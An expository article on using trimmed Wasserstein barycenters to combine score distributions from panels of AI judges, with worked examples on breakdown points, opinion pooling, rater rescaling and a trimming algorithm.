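# Trimmed Wasserstein barycenters for combining AI judges, and whether corrupted judges can be excluded

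## AI judges, Wasserstein distance and corrupted reports

A trimmed Wasserstein barycenter is a robust average of probability distributions. Statisticians developed it to combine several estimates of one distribution when a few may be badly wrong. The method drops the most discrepant estimates and averages the rest. It measures discrepancy by how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into another. A similar problem arises when several AI models grade the same piece of work. Developers use language models, often several at once, to score chatbot answers, summaries and translations, and one faulty model can distort the combined grade. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have applied trimmed Wasserstein barycenters to such panels. The theorems concern distributions in general, and the measurements come from panels that combine their scores in other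 ways, so claims that join the two are inferences.

In a simple example, five models grade the accuracy of a machine-written summary of a news article on a scale from 1 to 5. Four give it about a 4. The fifth produces malformed output, which the software that reads the grades records as a 1, so the average falls from about 4 to about 3.4. Can a rule for combining the reports keep a corrupted minority from moving the result when nobody knows in advance which reports are corrupted?

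### What a judge reports

An AI judge is a model that scores or compares outputs, and a panel is a set of k judges that evaluate the same item. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, divide a judge into a language model, a rubric that fixes the attributes and the score range, and a parser that extracts a number from the model's text. They count the parser as part of the judge because its failures affect the scores. A reward model is a judge trained to output a number directly, usually with no upper or lower limit.

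When a language model is about to give a grade, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including each grade. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, convert the model's raw values for the score tokens into probabilities that sum to one, which form the judgment distribution. Most systems keep only its mode, the most likely grade, but *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that very different distributions can have the same mode. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, give the example of two judges that both give a grade of 4, one with nearly all its probability on 4 and the other with probability on 3, 4 and 5.

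The discarded information is useful. Wang and colleagues tested four judge models against human preferences between pairs of answers, and the mean of the judgment distribution beat the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. But a narrow distribution can result from the prompt as well as from a clear case. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before scoring single answers, the average standard deviation of its judgment distribution on one test set fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to the model committing to one line of reasoning.

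Panel software mostly works with single numbers. For example, the Python package *UQLM* (2025) returns each judge's score with the average, minimum and median. Liu and colleagues instead combine the full distributions of six small judges, using a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each score. This rewards agreement, but they note that one judge with a near-zero probability on the correct score can lower that score's probability for the whole panel, unless the judge has very little weight. If four judges give a score probability 0.5 and a fifth gives it 0.0001, the equal-weight geometric mean, before rescaling, is less than a fifth of what it would be if all five had given 0.5. The geometric mean also ignores the order of the scores, so it treats 5 as no closer to 4 than 1 is.

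### Distance between two reports

Wasserstein distance takes the order and spacing of scores into account. Each judgment distribution can be pictured as a pile of sand along the scale. A transport plan lists how much sand moves from each position in one pile to each position in the other. Each plan has a total, which is the sum over all moves of the amount moved times the squared distance. W2, the version used with barycenters, is the square root of the smallest possible total.

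Suppose judge A puts all its probability on 4, and judge B puts 0.25 on 3, 0.5 on 4 and 0.25 on 5. The optimal plan for turning A into B leaves half the probability at 4 and moves a quarter down one point and a quarter up one point. The average squared move is 0.25 × 1² + 0.25 × 1² = 0.5, so W2 is √0.5, or about 0.71, even though the two judges have the same mode and mean. A judge with all its probability on 5 is at distance 1 from A, and a judge with all its probability on 1 is at distance 3.

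On a line there is no need to search for the cheapest plan, because it always matches sand in order, lowest with lowest. The quantile function of a distribution gives, for each u between 0 and 1, the score below or at which a share u of the probability lies. If F and G are the quantile functions of P and R, then

W2(P, R)² = ∫₀¹ (F(u) − G(u))² du.

For A the quantile function is 4 throughout. For B it is 3 up to u = 0.25, then 4 up to u = 0.75, then 5. The squared difference is 1 on the first and last quarters and 0 in between, which gives 0.5 again. Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Consensus Aggregation in the Wasserstein Space. Application to Location-Scatter Families*, also note that the squared distance is the sum of the squared difference between the means and the squared distance between the distributions after both are centred. Between B and a judge that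 puts all its probability on 1, the means contribute 3² = 9 and the shapes 0.5, so W2 is the square root of 9.5, about 3.1. Most of the distance between a grossly wrong report and a sound one comes from the difference in their means.

### The barycenter

The ordinary mean of some numbers is the point with the smallest average squared distance to them. The Wasserstein barycenter, or Fréchet mean, carries this definition over to distributions. Given reports P₁, …, Pₖ and weights λ₁, …, λₖ that sum to one, it is the distribution P that minimises

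λ₁W2(P, P₁)² + … + λₖW2(P, Pₖ)².

On a line the quantile formula turns this into a separate problem for each u, namely to find the number with the smallest weighted squared distance to F₁(u), …, Fₖ(u). The answer is their weighted average. An average of non-decreasing functions is itself non-decreasing, so these values form a valid quantile function, and the barycenter's quantile function is simply

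B(u) = λ₁F₁(u) + … + λₖFₖ(u).

In several dimensions, the barycenter may not be unique. *Multi-transport Distributional Regression* (2026) states that it is unique if at least one of the distributions has a density, but distributions of grades on a five-point scale have none. On a line, the barycenter is unique even without a density, as *Wasserstein Transfer Learning* (2025) notes.

Averaging quantiles differs from averaging probabilities. If one judge is certain of 2 and another is certain of 4, averaging their probabilities puts half on 2 and half on 4, a two-peaked distribution that resembles neither report. The barycenter, which averages quantiles, puts everything on 3. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues prefer the barycenter for the same reason when combining normal distributions, since a mixture of them is generally not normal and can look quite unlike its components.

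Suppose the panel for the news summary consists of judges A, B, C, D and the faulty judge E. C splits its probability evenly between 4 and 5, and D between 3 and 4. Each quantile function is constant on each quarter of the interval from 0 to 1, and the barycenter's value in each column is the average of the judges' values.

| Report | Lowest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest quarter | Mean |
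|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| E (faulty) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Barycenter of A to D | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Barycenter of A to E | 3 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

Every sound judge assigns a probability of at least 50% to the summary deserving a 4 or better, but that probability is zero in the barycenter that includes E.

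### Corrupted reports

A corrupted report can be anything, with no assumed relation to the item's quality. If m of the k judges give corrupted reports, the corrupted fraction is ε = m/k. The usual model comes from Peter Huber's 1964 paper *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (reprinted 1992), which dealt with normal data that contain some contamination. Acharya and colleagues adapt it to judges. On each item, judge i has a probability πᵢ of failing. If it does not fail, its score comes from a distribution centred on the true score; if it fails, its score comes from an arbitrary distribution. Whoever combines the scores cannot see whether a judge failed. The model does not cover errors that all the judges share, because it assumes that uncorrupted reports are right on average.

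In the tests by Acharya and colleagues, the parser recorded a zero whenever it could not read a judge's output. Across 13 judges, this happened on 0.59% of items from HelpSteer 2, a set of model responses with human ratings, and on 3.38% of items from its successor, HelpSteer 3. The smallest judge failed on 33% of the multilingual items in HelpSteer 3. These rates are a lower bound on corrupted reports, since a judge can also return a readable score that is wrong.

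In a table of scores with a row for each judge and a column for each item, a judge that is always bad, such as one that gives nearly everything top marks, spoils a whole row, while judges that fail only on some items spoil scattered cells. *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) reviews the consequences of scattered bad cells for data tables in general. If each cell goes bad independently with probability p, the chance that a row of d cells contains at least one bad cell is 1 − (1 − p)ᵈ. At p = 5%, this is 51% for 14 cells and 97% for 70. Excluding every judge that has ever failed would therefore soon leave no judges on the panel.

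Combining the reports item by item avoids most of this. If each of five judges fails independently on 5% of items, three or more fail together on roughly one item in 860. That figure depends heavily on independence, and judges' errors tend to be correlated. Treating each judge's scores on all items as one long vector is riskier. Hubert and colleagues give a bound for every averaging rule whose result rotates with the data. For five judges and five items, the bound means that one failure per judge, each on a different item, can be enough to move the combined vector arbitrarily far. When the reports are combined item by item, the same failures leave four sound reports out of five on every item.

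Failures can also be deliberate. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) contrasts Huber's model with strong contamination, in which an adversary looks at the data before replacing some of it. On a panel, this adversary would control a few judges and know what the others reported. Guarantees against such an adversary also cover parser errors, as long as the number of bad reports on an item stays within the limit they assume.

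### One report can move the barycenter any distance

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest fraction of its inputs that, if corrupted, can move its output arbitrarily far. According to *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005), Frank Hampel introduced the idea in 1968, and David Donoho and Huber gave the finite-sample version in 1983. The arithmetic mean of k numbers has breakdown point 1/k, the lowest possible, because corrupting one number is enough to move the mean arbitrarily far.

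The plain barycenter does no better, because its mean equals the weighted average of the reported means, as averaging the formula for B(u) over all u shows. Suppose the five judges were reward models with no limits on their scores, and A to D had reported the values in the table. Their means add up to 16, so judge E could bring the panel's mean to −100 by reporting a mean of −516, since (16 − 516)/5 = −100. Adding sound judges does not solve the problem. Acharya and colleagues prove for simple averaging that the bias has no upper bound at any panel size, because the corrupted value can grow in step with the number of judges.

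Smoothing a barycenter does not raise its breakdown point. Computing barycenters of large distributions takes a lot of computation, so practitioners often add an entropy term, which penalises transport plans that concentrate on few routes and makes the optimisation easier. The Sinkhorn version also subtracts half of the entropic cost of transporting the barycenter to itself. *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces* (Bonnet-Weill, Tacchi-Bénard and Zaupa, November 2026) proves that the plain, entropic and Sinkhorn barycenters all have a breakdown point equal to the smallest positive weight in the panel. With k equally weighted judges, this is 1/k, which shrinks towards zero as the panel grows.

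Their proof compares the barycenter with a copy shifted slightly along the scale. The shift leaves every entropy term unchanged, so the transport costs must balance on their own at the optimum. With squared distances, the barycenter's mean must therefore equal the weighted average of the reported means, as before. A similar balance condition holds for other powers of distance above 1, and one report concentrated at a remote point upsets it. They prove the same breakdown point for linearized W2 barycenters, which measure distances through a fixed reference distribution, and conjecture that it holds for other powers.

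A single corrupted judge still cannot dictate the whole distribution. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues show this for round bell curves, where one bad input can give the barycenter any mean but cannot shrink its spread below a minimum set by the other inputs. The quantile formula gives the same result for scores on a line. Judge E's quantile function can never decrease, so it cannot cancel the rise in the others. In the table, the barycenter of A to D rises by 1 from the lowest to the highest quarter. With E included it rises by 0.8, the smallest rise that any report from E could produce. An attacker can therefore shift the panel's verdict more easily than make the panel look unanimous.

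The definition of breakdown that Bonnet-Weill and colleagues use does not apply to a scale from 1 to 5, because it requires a space in which values can move arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather observe that prior knowledge of the range makes a breakdown point of 1 possible. Oja (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, considers a different definition, under which a rule breaks once the set of values that corruption can produce no longer depends on the sound data. Under that definition, the mean of non-negative numbers does not break until every one of them is corrupt, and the same holds for grades from 1 to 5. But two bad judges out of five can still move the panel's mean by as much as 1.6 points, so the useful quantity for bounded grades is the size of the possible shift. For the plain barycenter's mean, this shift is at most ε times the length of the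 scale.

### Why no rule survives the corruption of half the panel

Trimming is meant to improve on 1/k by reducing the weight of discrepant reports before averaging. There is a limit to what it or any comparable rule can achieve. A rule is translation-equivariant if adding the same number c to every score in every report adds c to the result. Barycenters and the usual medians have this property, which is a natural requirement for reward models because their zero point is often arbitrary.

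Suppose six reward models score an answer, three of them near 4 and three near 104. The truth may be near 4 and someone has added 100 to three of the scores, or it may be near 104 and someone has subtracted 100 from three. The reports are the same either way, so a rule that treats all parts of the scale alike cannot identify the corrupted scores from them.

Oja condenses the proof into one identity. It compares two corrupted versions of an honest panel of even size. The first version adds c to all the scores in the first half of the panel, and the second subtracts c from all the scores in the second half. Every score in the first version is then c higher than in the second, so an equivariant rule must give results exactly c apart. Suppose corrupting half of the reports could never move the result by more than some amount M. Both results would then lie within M of the honest one, and so within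 2M of each other, which is impossible when c is larger than 2M.

For a panel of k judges, the argument caps the breakdown point at (k + 1)/2, rounded down and then divided by k. A panel of three or four judges can therefore withstand at most one corrupted report, and a panel of five at most two. A contribution to the *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005) recalls that Donoho had this bound for ordinary location estimates in 1982 and that it is sharp. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues extend it to rules on any metric space that has a counterpart of unlimited translation. Distributions under W2 qualify because sliding them all along the scale by the same amount doesn't change the distances between them. Medians of distributions attain the bound.

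The argument depends entirely on equivariance. Without that requirement, a rule could always answer 3, which never breaks down but gives no information about the item. Davies and Gather point to a subtler gap in their own proof. It covers a sample such as 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 together with an exact copy shifted by a large amount. If one number in the copy changes by 0.01, the two groups are no longer interchangeable, and it becomes easy to devise an equivariant rule that does not break down. The reply in the published discussion was that breakdown concerns the worst case, so one sample that causes it is enough. That standard may be too strict for random faults, since parser errors are unlikely to reproduce the sound reports at a constant offset. But an attacker who controls half the panel and can read the other half's reports can produce such a sample by copying them and adding a constant.

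## Averaging score distributions from raters who use a scale differently

Judges can disagree even when none of their reports is corrupted, because they use the same scale in different ways. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. The grades from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models spread over most of the scale, while those from two Qwen3 models clustered near 10. An 8 may therefore be a good grade from one judge and a poor one from another. Rewording the prompt also shifted the GPT-OSS grades but barely changed how those models ranked the solutions (rank correlations were above 0.9).

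Wasserstein distance can measure such differences. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) used it to compare two commercial models that graded an AI dental hygiene coach. Their score distributions were 0.090 apart on average across the grading criteria, and 0.165 apart on correctness. These distributions cover all the scores a judge gives across many items, unlike judgment distributions, so two judges can have the same distribution and still disagree about individual items.

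### Reading a distribution from a judge

Token probabilities give the judgment distribution most directly. For a yes-or-no verdict, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that express "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no". Commercial services often return only the most likely tokens (the top 20 in that paper). A score outside the list then gets zero probability, which hardly affects the mean but can greatly affect other averages.

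If a service doesn't reveal token probabilities, users can run the judge several times with some randomness and count the scores. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) requests eight scores in one call and averages them. Eight draws estimate a mean reasonably well but often miss unlikely scores. A score with a 5% probability fails to appear about two-thirds of the time. For judges that reason before grading, repeated runs have the advantage that each can follow a different line of reasoning, whereas the token probabilities from a single run depend on that run's reasoning.

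Wang and colleagues had AI judges pick the better of two answers and found that using the mean of the judgment distribution usually beat using the mode. They tested the judges on 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench, two collections with human preferences. A correct pick earned one point and a tie half a point. When GPT-4o scored each answer separately from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, using the mean instead of the mode raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%. For the much smaller Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 62.7% to 72.1%.

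Most of GPT-4o's gain came from breaking ties. It gave both answers the same modal score in 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the right answer in 72% of those. Comparing the two distributions quantile by quantile gave 87.9% accuracy, no better than comparing their means. Liu and colleagues found something similar with panels of judges. Their aggregator's rank correlation with human scores was 0.367 when it used each judge's mode and mean, and 0.378 when it also used other summaries of the probabilities, a difference that could be due to chance. For ranking answers, then, the mean contains most of the useful information. The full distribution matters more for decisions that depend on uncertainty, such as whether to send an item to a human.

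A judge's distribution may also be a poor guide to how people would grade. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained two small open models to reproduce the spread of human ratings. For each item they computed the share p(s) of people who chose label s, and trained the judge's probabilities q(s) to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)).

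The KL divergence from the human distribution to the judge's is zero when the two match, and it grows without limit as the judge's probability for a label that some people chose approaches zero. A second term in the training objective rewarded the judge for assigning high probability to the most common human label. Because a few raters give only a rough estimate of human opinion, Chen and colleagues also trained the judge against the small change to each human distribution that most increased the loss.

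On news summaries that people had graded from 1 to 5, the KL divergence for Qwen2.5-7B was 4.94 before training. Ordinary training on the most common grade cut it to 0.74, and the new method cut it to 0.52. GPT-4o, without training on these grades, had 2.82. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on human grades in any form. The new method's distributional target made a bigger difference in judging whether one sentence follows from another, where it reduced the divergence from 0.72 to 0.31. Because KL divergence ignores the order of the labels, this training does not teach a judge that 4 is a smaller error than 1 when people chose 5.

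### Three averages of the same two reports

Suppose judge A puts 80% on a score of 2 and 20% on 3, while judge B puts 80% on 4 and 20% on 5. The mixture, which forecasters call the linear pool, averages the two judges' probabilities for each score. The barycenter averages their quantiles, which are 2 for A and 4 for B up to the quantile level u = 0.8, and 3 and 5 above it. The logarithmic pool, which Liu and colleagues use, takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each score and rescales the results to sum to 1.

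| Report or average | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.40 |
| Judge B | 0 | 0 | 80% | 20% | 4.2 | 0.40 |
| Mixture | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 3.2 | 1.08 |
| Barycenter | 0 | 80% | 20% | 0 | 3.2 | 0.40 |
| Logarithmic pool | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The logarithmic pool is undefined here. Every score gets zero probability from at least one judge, so every geometric mean is zero and they can't be rescaled to sum to one. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) avoids this by defining the pool only for reports without zeros. Liu and colleagues add a tiny constant to each probability before taking logarithms. With equal weights and no further sharpening, this would give about 33% on 2, 17% on 3, 33% on 4 and 17% on 5, which is similar to the mixture.

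A single zero probability can also decide the outcome when the reports overlap. Suppose four judges put 90% on 4 and 10% on 3, and a fifth puts everything on 3. Because the fifth judge gives 4 a probability of zero, the logarithmic pool does too, and puts everything on 3. The mixture still puts 72% on 4, and the barycenter puts 90% on 3.8. A near-zero probability has a similar but weaker effect.

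The logarithmic pool's sensitivity to near-zero probabilities is useful when they reflect evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a monster under one of three beds. If one expert nearly rules out the first bed and another nearly rules out the second, the third is the obvious place to look. The logarithmic pool gives the third bed a probability of 94.6%, while the mixture gives it only 49.98%. The same work reports that logarithmic pooling typically beats the mixture on real forecasts. But the experts in the example have different evidence, while AI judges usually read the same text, so a near-zero probability from one judge may just be overconfidence.

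A weak judge can make combined scores much worse in practice. When Liu and colleagues combined six judges of machine translations on a scale from 1 to 5, the learned logarithmic pool had a rank correlation with human scores of only 0.038. Keeping the best two judges and retraining raised it to 0.165. They identified one model as especially harmful, but the original pool had already given that model negligible weight, so a veto by one judge cannot fully explain the low correlation.

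All three averages minimise a total discrepancy from the reports, but each measures it differently. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) notes that the mixture P minimises the weighted sum of KL(Pᵢ‖P), while the logarithmic pool minimises the weighted sum of KL(P‖Pᵢ). The second sum is infinite if P gives any probability to a score that some judge gave zero probability, so a single judge can veto a score. The barycenter uses squared W2 distance, which stays finite even when the distributions don't overlap. For a similar reason, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a Wasserstein distance to compare the quality estimates of AI judges and people.

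### Putting raters on a common scale

*How should we aggregate ratings?* (Raban, 2024) applies barycenters to ratings from people who use a scale differently. Suppose one person usually rates films between 3 and 7, and another gives half of all films a 9 and the rest a 10. A 9 is exceptional praise from the first person but puts a film in the second person's bottom half. The method corrects for this difference using each rater's scores across many items.

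In Raban's model, each item has a true quality q between 0 and 1, and each rater turns q into a score through a personal function. These functions can stretch or squeeze the scale, and they can also reorder items. The model assumes that the distribution of true qualities is the barycenter of the score distributions in the whole population of raters. It also assumes that, once everyone's scores are on this common scale, better items get higher scores on average. Without the second assumption, we could not tell from the data whether the population ranks everything correctly or backwards.

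The estimator works in three steps:

1. It computes the barycenter of the raters' score distributions, which serves as the common scale.
2. It replaces each score with the value at the same percentile of the common scale, and averages these values for each item.
3. It stretches the averages, without changing their order, until their distribution matches the common scale.

If all raters agree on the order of the items, this procedure gives exactly the ordinary average. Differences in scale alone therefore do not make the ordinary average inconsistent, where "inconsistent" means that some error remains however many raters there are. This problem arises when raters also disagree about the order.

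In Raban's example, true qualities q are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Rater i reports 0.5 + cᵢ(q − 0.5), where a negative cᵢ reverses the order and the average absolute value of cᵢ is 1. If every cᵢ is 1 or −1 and a quarter of raters reverse the order, the ordinary average tends to 0.5 + 0.5(q − 0.5). This pulls scores toward 0.5, so an item with quality 0.7 gets 0.6, and adding raters does not correct the error. The third step of the estimator undoes this compression.

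The ordinary average can even reverse the ranking, because raters who use more of the scale have more influence on it. Suppose seven of ten raters from the same model rank the items correctly but use a narrow range (cᵢ = 4/7), while the other three rank them backwards over a wide range (cᵢ = −2). An item of quality 0.7 then averages 0.46, and one of quality 0.3 averages 0.54. On the common scale, each rater's scores have the same spread, so the seven correct raters outweigh the other three and the items get 0.58 and 0.42. The final stretch restores 0.7 and 0.3.

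For a finite set of items, Raban proves that the expected error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k as the number of raters k grows, the best possible rate. The guarantee is weak for small panels because part of the bound is 1/(2√k), which for five raters is already 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof also assumes that the raters are independent draws from a population, which is doubtful for language models with similar training data.

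Raban tested the method on 46 million ratings from MyAnimeList, where users rate Japanese animation from 1 to 10. On average, users gave at least their own mean score to 70.0% of the titles they had seen from the estimator's top 50, compared with 64.9% for the top 50 by ordinary average. In head-to-head comparisons of titles, the two rankings agreed with the majority of users about equally often, at 85.2% and 85.5%. Raban notes that a randomised trial would give stronger evidence, since the website had already been recommending titles by their ordinary average.

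For AI judges, developers could build each judge's score distribution from a large batch of items, use it to rescale that judge's scores to the common scale, and then combine the judges' reports on a new item. Rescaling cannot separate items that a judge has given the same score, so it would help little with a judge that gives nearly everything a 10. Raban's results concern the common scale and do not show that the barycenter is the best way to combine several judgment distributions for one item.

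### A score that neither judge favours

In the example with judges A and B, the barycenter puts 80% on a score of 3, although A gives that score 20% and B gives it nothing. The barycenter is also as narrow as either report, so it doesn't show that the two judges disagree.

Whether this is a fault depends on why the judges differ. If A scores about two points lower than B on most items, A is probably just stricter, and 3 is a sensible compromise. But if they usually agree, and differ here because only A noticed a false claim, the answer probably deserves either a 2 or a 4, and the mixture describes the situation better. A rule that sends an answer to a human when the probability of a 2 or lower exceeds 25% would send this one under the mixture, which gives 40%, but not under the barycenter, which gives zero. Picking the answer with the highest mean score would give the same result with either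 method, because the mixture and the barycenter always have the same mean.

Mixtures, by contrast, become less sharp as the individual forecasts grow more diverse and can end up underconfident, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022). On a line, the quantile formula shows that the mixture's variance exceeds the barycenter's by the average squared W2 distance from the reports to the barycenter. In the example, the mixture's variance is 1.16, the barycenter's is 0.16, and the average squared distance is 1. Publishing the average squared distance next to the barycenter would therefore show users when the judges disagree.

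The mixture is clearly preferable when the labels have no meaningful midpoint. If one judge gives "yes" a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, the mixture gives it 50%. With "no" coded as 0 and "yes" as 1, the barycenter puts 80% of the probability at 0.5, which is not a possible verdict.

### Trimmed opinion pools

Forecasters have combined trimming with mixtures since at least 2014, mainly to improve calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. A mixture of diverse forecasts tends to be too wide, and *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) proposes exterior trimming to correct this. One version drops the forecasts with the lowest and highest means and mixes the rest. If the forecasters are overconfident and similar, the mixture is too narrow, and the paper recommends interior trimming, which drops the forecasts with moderate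 means. Tests on surveys of professional forecasters in the United States and Europe showed that trimmed mixtures can outperform the plain mixture.

*A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (2020) adapts the method by averaging the quantiles of the forecasts that remain after trimming. With equal weights, this average is the barycenter of those forecasts.

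Good calibration and protection against corruption can require opposite kinds of trimming. On the news-summary panel, judges A to E have mean scores of 4, 4, 4.5, 3.5 and 1, and E is faulty. Exterior trimming of one report at each end removes E but also removes C, a sound judge, and raises the panel's mean from 3.4 to 3.83. Interior trimming of the middle three would leave only C and E, with a mean of 2.75.

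Trimming by means can also keep a corrupted report. Suppose E instead put 25% on 1 and 75% on 5, which gives a mean of 4. Exterior trimming would drop C and D and keep E, although E's W2 distance from A is about 1.7, more than twice that of C or D.

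## Trimmed Wasserstein barycenters and their tests on hospital and sky-survey data

Instead of trimming by means, one can discard the reports that lie farthest, in W2 distance, from the centre of the panel. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues choose the centre and the discarded reports together. This avoids measuring distances from the plain barycenter, which is unreliable because corrupted reports pull it towards themselves. They call the result a wide consensus because it represents most of the reports.

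### Choosing the centre and the weights together

Each report Pᵢ starts with a weight λᵢ, which is 1/k if the panel treats its judges equally. The trimming level α is the share of the total weight that the method discards. The α-trimmed barycenter is the distribution P that, together with a set of retained weights w₁, …, wₖ, minimises

w₁W2(P, P₁)² + … + wₖW2(P, Pₖ)²,

where each wᵢ lies between 0 and λᵢ and the retained weights sum to 1 − α. The upper limit on each weight is essential. Without it, the method could put all the weight on one report, use that report as the centre and reach a total of zero. Dividing the smallest total by 1 − α gives the trimmed variance, which is the average squared distance from the retained reports to their centre.

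For any given weights, the best centre is the barycenter of the reports with those weights. With five equal judges and α = 0.2, we therefore only need to leave out each judge in turn and compare the variances of the remaining groups of four. The table gives these variances for the news-summary panel with both versions of the faulty judge E.

| Judge left out | Variance if E puts everything on 1 | Variance if E puts 25% on 1 and 75% on 5 |
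|---|---|---|
| A | 1.91 | 0.53 |
| B | 1.88 | 0.63 |
| C | 1.66 | 0.53 |
| D | 2.03 | 0.53 |
| E | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The method returns the barycenter of A to D both times. It discards even the second version of E, which exterior trimming kept.

The weight to discard doesn't always match a whole number of judges. At α = 0.3, the method removes all of E's weight of 0.2 and another 0.1 from a second judge, which keeps the other half of its weight. This partial trimming never has to affect more than one report, because fully discarding one report before starting on the next is always at least as good as partly discarding several.

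Trimming here discards reports and leaves the probabilities inside the retained ones unchanged. *Huber-Wasserstein barycenters for robust distribution-valued data* (Cardoso-Perelló and González-Sanz, 2026) describes a 2008 method that instead trimmed probability within two distributions before comparing them. The paper itself proposes a barycenter that limits the influence of large discrepancies without discarding any report.

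### The retained reports fill a ball

At the solution, every fully retained report is at least as close to the trimmed barycenter as every discarded one. If the method kept a report at distance 2 and discarded one at distance 1, it could lower the total by moving weight from the first to the second while holding the centre fixed. The retained reports therefore lie in a ball around the barycenter, with any partly trimmed report on its surface. In the example, A to D are all within 0.53 of their barycenter. E is 3.03 away if it puts all its probability on 1, and 1.47 away if it splits its probability between 1 and 5.

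Statisticians call this kind of trimming impartial because nobody decides in advance which side to cut. Exterior trimming always cuts both sides, so it removed the sound judge C from the panel. The trimmed barycenter can discard reports from one side or both, and it can also remove a report whose mean is normal but whose shape is odd. Changing the scale doesn't affect which reports remain inside the ball, because multiplying every score by 20, for example, also multiplies every distance by 20.

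A corrupted report can still lie inside the ball. Suppose E ignores the summary and puts 75% on 3 and 25% on 4. Leaving out E gives a variance of 0.219, as before, but leaving out C gives 0.203. The method therefore discards C, a sound judge with a mean of 4.5, and the panel's mean falls to 3.69. The plain barycenter of all five would have given 3.85, which is closer to the mean of 4 that A to D give without E. In this case trimming increases the damage from a modest error, though it eliminates the damage from a gross one. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues make a related criticism of the breakdown point, which does not account for bounded shifts.

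### Existence and consistency

Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues prove that a trimmed barycenter exists for every α strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem covers finite panels and any probability law that generates reports, such as a random draw from all the judges a developer could recruit. Each report must have a finite variance, but the law may produce very distant reports so often that the average squared distance between reports is infinite. A plain barycenter requires that average to be finite.

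The proof first shows that good candidates for the centre stay within a bounded region. Some ball of reports contains more than a share α of the total weight, and the method can discard only α, so part of the weight in this ball must remain. If the centre moved ever farther away, its squared distance to that remaining weight would grow without limit, and the total would move away from its minimum. A limiting argument then shows that one of the good candidates attains the minimum.

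The second theorem establishes consistency. If judges' reports are independent draws from one law with a unique trimmed barycenter, the panel's trimmed barycenter converges to the law's with probability one as the panel grows, and the trimmed variance converges too. If the law has several trimmed barycenters, a related theorem shows that the panel's trimmed barycenter gets close to the set of them but may keep moving from one to another. Neither theorem bounds the error of a panel of fixed size.

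On a line, each choice of weights has only one barycenter, so uniqueness fails only when different choices of weights tie. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues give the example of values spread evenly between 0 and 1. At α = 0.2, the method keeps an interval of length 0.8. Every such interval has the same variance, so the centre can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. They consider such cases rare in practice and suggest that a poor choice of α may cause them.

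Ties are easy to produce on a small panel with coarse grades. At α = 0.4, trimming removes a second judge from the news-summary panel, in addition to E. Removing C or D gives the same trimmed variance, 0.167, but the panel's mean is 3.83 without C and 4.17 without D. Token probabilities would rarely produce an exact tie, but a near-tie is almost as bad, because a tiny change in one report could switch which judge is removed and move the mean by a third of a point.

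Convergence also doesn't guarantee that the result is correct. As the panel grows, its result approaches the trimmed barycenter of the distribution that generates the reports, which includes any mistakes the judges tend to make. Suppose 80% of the available judges miss a false claim in an answer and put all their probability on 4, while 20% notice it and put all of theirs on 2. The trimmed barycenter of this population at α = 0.2 is exactly 4. If the answer deserves a 2, a larger panel only makes the wrong result more stable. The plain barycenter tends to 3.6, which is also wrong but slightly closer to 2 because it includes the judges who noticed the false claim.

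The assumption of independent draws is as doubtful for AI judges here as in Raban's proof, and an adversary's reports need not follow any fixed distribution. *Robust, sub-Gaussian mean estimators in metric spaces* (2025) studies samples that an adversary has partly replaced, but it uses a different estimator, which compares possible centres in pairs and trims the differences between their squared distances to the data.

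### Computing a trimmed barycenter

The centre determines which reports to keep, and the kept reports determine the centre. The algorithm of Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues alternates between the two:

1. Choose a random starting centre.
2. Compute the W2 distance from the centre to each report.
3. Rank the reports from nearest to farthest.
4. Keep the full weights of the nearest reports until the total reaches 1 − α. Reduce the weight of the report that crosses this limit to fit, and set the remaining weights to zero.
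5. Divide the retained weights by 1 − α, so that they sum to one, and compute the barycenter with these weights. This is the new centre.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the centre stops changing.
7. Record the trimmed variance and start again from another random centre. After a moderate number of starts, return the solution with the smallest trimmed variance.

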